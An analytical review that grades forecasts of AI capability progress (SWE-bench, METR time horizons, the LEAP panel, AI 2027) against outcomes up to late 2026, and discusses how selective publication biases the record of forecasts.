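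By January 2026, the best result Anthropic had reported was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5. On the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent that can only type commands, the same model solved about 74%. That agent isn't identical to the one Pimpale and colleagues used, but it is close enough for a rough grade:

| Agent | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Error if no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
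| Simple | 54% | About 74% | −20 points | −41 points |
| Best available | 87% | About 81% | +6 points | −19 points |

Both forecasts were more accurate than assuming no progress, but the forecast for the simple agent was too low and the one for the best agent was too high. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two agents, and the actual gap was about 7. Newer models reason at length and check their own work, which probably leaves less for elaborate software around them to add. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored this kind of reasoning.

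The high forecast may have overshot because its S-curve had a ceiling of 100%. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. If even a perfect model can't score 100%, a curve that approaches 100% will be too high near the top. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

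The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, were 55% for the simple agent and 66% for the best one. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but it gave the model ten attempts at each exercise. Both forecasts were probably too low, though the extra attempts make it unclear by how much. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the forecast was 0.73 on a scale where 1 matches human experts. This forecast extended a series of eight scores that METR had supplied, so only a score from the same set-up could test it.

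Pimpale and colleagues also expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench interval is almost eight years wide, so an outcome inside it would be only weak evidence that the forecast was good, and a developer could not have used it to plan.

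### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Cotra extended the 2019 to 2025 doubling rate to the end of 2026, which gave slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra then raised the median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put the 80th percentile at 40 hours.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, which made the forecast look too low. The estimate's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was too wide to refute the forecast, so Cotra relied partly on the raw results. Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably. In March, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

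METR's November 2026 update gives a provisional answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the report assumes the usual 50% success rate and a 40-hour week, the outcome is already at Cotra's 80th percentile. On that reading, Cotra's median was about 0.7 doublings too low, or nearly three months of progress at the new rate. The simple trend was one doubling too low, so Cotra's adjustment removed about a quarter of the error.

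The March guess may be an overcorrection. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a 100-hour one would take 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the new rate. Models newer than GPT-6 Astra may still close some of that gap before the year ends.

The same result can test forecasts based only on fitted trends. The first row of this table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon, and the others start from the 5.3 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.5:

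| Doubling time | When METR published it | Forecast date for 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, since 2019 | March 2025 | April 2028 |
| 196 days, since 2019 | January 2026 | June 2027 |
| 131 days, since 2023 | January 2026 | December 2026 |
| 89 days, since 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 |

A model had reached 40 hours by 20 November, when METR published its update. The March 2025 trend was at least 16 months too slow, and the long-run trend from January 2026 was about seven months too slow. The newsletter Understanding AI, extending a doubling time of six to seven months, also placed week-long tasks in 2027. The 131-day trend was at least three weeks too slow, a good result for a forecast made ten months earlier. Whether the 89-day trend was too fast depends on which model first reached 40 hours and when it came out.

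These grades compare a forecast on one set of tasks with an outcome on another. Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, and an error common to all of them would shift the result. If that error were as large as the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler considered for the earlier tasks, the 40-hour result could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Cotra's original median is within that range, and the revised guess is just above it.

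Fithian recommended in October that readers interpret time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. The update by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on time-horizon diagnostics and on how METR estimated difficulty.

Long horizons are hard to measure partly because long tasks may be made up of shorter ones. Cotra argues that a team can split up a month-long project in a way that it couldn't usefully split up an hour of debugging. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects by dividing them into pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole. A colleague at METR has proposed instead measuring the calendar time a large team would need. If that measure were adopted, a forecast of a one-month horizon would have to be redefined before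 anyone could settle it.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A correct forecast of the time horizon would not have shown this, because the horizon is measured mostly on tasks that software can check.

### Forecasts based on judgement

Many published forecasts come from people's judgement rather than from a fitted curve. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of them. They included Todd's own answers to LEAP, a panel that puts the same questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). The table shows four forecasts for the end of 2026:

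| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

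All four forecasts were too low, even though Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most of the panel did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress somewhat more than experts did. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted an event within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasts assumed a rate about halfway between the old and new rates. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a steadily growing curve it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A fitted S-curve accounts for this automatically.

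Judgement forecasts are not fully independent of trend forecasts. If the panel started from GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, its forecast of 3 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about six months, close to the long-run trend. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implies 4.4 months from the same starting point, close to METR's later estimate of 131 days (4.3 months). The panel's error may therefore repeat the error in the long-run trend, rather than being separate evidence that forecasts underestimate progress.

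Some forecasts had no trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes. Todd describes the problem as apparently solved but says the solution has not yet been formally validated. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly from an expectation that AI would progress much more slowly on new insights than on problems with known answers.

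Expecting slow progress was right in some areas. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may prove too high.

### Forecasts that ran fast

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI begins to speed up its own development. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by tdo (2025), noted that the best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August. The forecast was 10 points too high, while a forecast of no progress would have been 11 points too low. *AI 2027* was also about four months ahead of the actual pace.

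Another commenter read the scenario's curve as forecasting an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached little more than one hour in February 2026, so the forecast was almost two doublings too high.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded it on results up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. Its staff argued that this grade might be slightly unfair because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. Their estimate of that help for the end of 2025 was roughly the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year, so the error in the starting level looked like slow growth.

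By November 2026, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, according to a calculation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The calculation used METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is weaker evidence than a benchmark score because METR's range for the total speedup is wide, from 1.3 to 3. It also measures a different quantity, so *AI 2027* can have been too fast on benchmarks in 2025 and too slow on AI's contribution to progress in 2026.

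In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described a similar fast scenario. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours, 1.8 doublings short, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 8-hour level about six months later. He had considered the scenario possible but had not given it a probability, so the miss is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy.

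Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that forecasts predict faster progress than actually occurs. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the length of task their models complete in real internal work. Naam compared these with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

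A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far more than any error in the METR forecasts above. But the two figures measure different things, because METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic checks, while work inside a company can depend on vague requests or missing information. If real work were harder by a constant factor, the horizon would be shorter but would grow at the same rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. This is better evidence than the size of the gap that the benchmark trend doesn't carry over to company work, though it covers only five months at one company.

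### Do trend forecasts run slow?

The misses went in both directions, so they don't support a general rule that trend forecasts underestimate progress. METR's March 2025 trend and Cotra's simple baseline underestimated it because they extended growth from before 2024 into a period of faster growth. The 131-day trend, fitted after growth sped up, was nearly right. *AI 2027* overestimated progress because its curve assumed that growth would keep accelerating, and the SWE-bench forecast by Pimpale and colleagues overestimated it near the top of the scale.

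Todd's largest misses were in programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI found most of the recent acceleration. These misses may not justify moving forecasts for other abilities earlier.

A correction for past errors should depend on their cause. Moving a forecast seven months earlier because the long-run trend was seven months too late makes sense only if the new forecast uses the same trend. If it already uses the faster rate, the correction counts the acceleration twice.

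### How selective publication distorts the record

People choose which forecasts to publish and which to revisit. Suppose 20 developers each forecast the score of their next model, and each has a 50% chance of being within 2 points. If only the successful ones publish, readers will see about ten accurate forecasts and conclude that the method almost always works, when it works half the time. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 may be biased in this way because the company chose what to report after it knew the outcome.

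A review written before the forecasts' deadline is biased towards finding forecasts that were too low. The highest score so far can only rise, so a forecast that is too low fails as soon as a model beats it, but one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Suppose that five of ten forecasts for the end of the year are too low and five are too high. By July, models might have beaten three of the low ones. A review written that month would list three forecasts that were too low and none that were too high, although the full record will show five of each.

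Cotra revisited the January forecast ten months early because it already looked too low, and several of the forecasts in Todd's October review had deadlines at the end of the year. A forecast of 32% is still badly wrong when the score has reached 94%, but we can't infer from the number of early misses what share of all forecasts were too low.

Forecasts that expected progress too soon can also be cited selectively. A writer who thinks AI is overhyped can pick the boldest scenario and the least favourable measure of real work. *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors considered most likely, but Todd points out that it was earlier than their median forecast. Treating the scenario as their median makes them look more overconfident than they were.

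A fair record needs a complete list of forecasts, made before the outcomes and scored on their planned dates. A panel such as LEAP helps because everyone answers the same questions and the answers are kept. By Todd's count of the formal forecasts in the review, three outcomes fell inside the stated intervals and two fell outside, both because progress was faster than expected. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about 26% of the time. Together, the five results are therefore much weaker evidence of overconfidence than the FrontierMath miss alone suggests.
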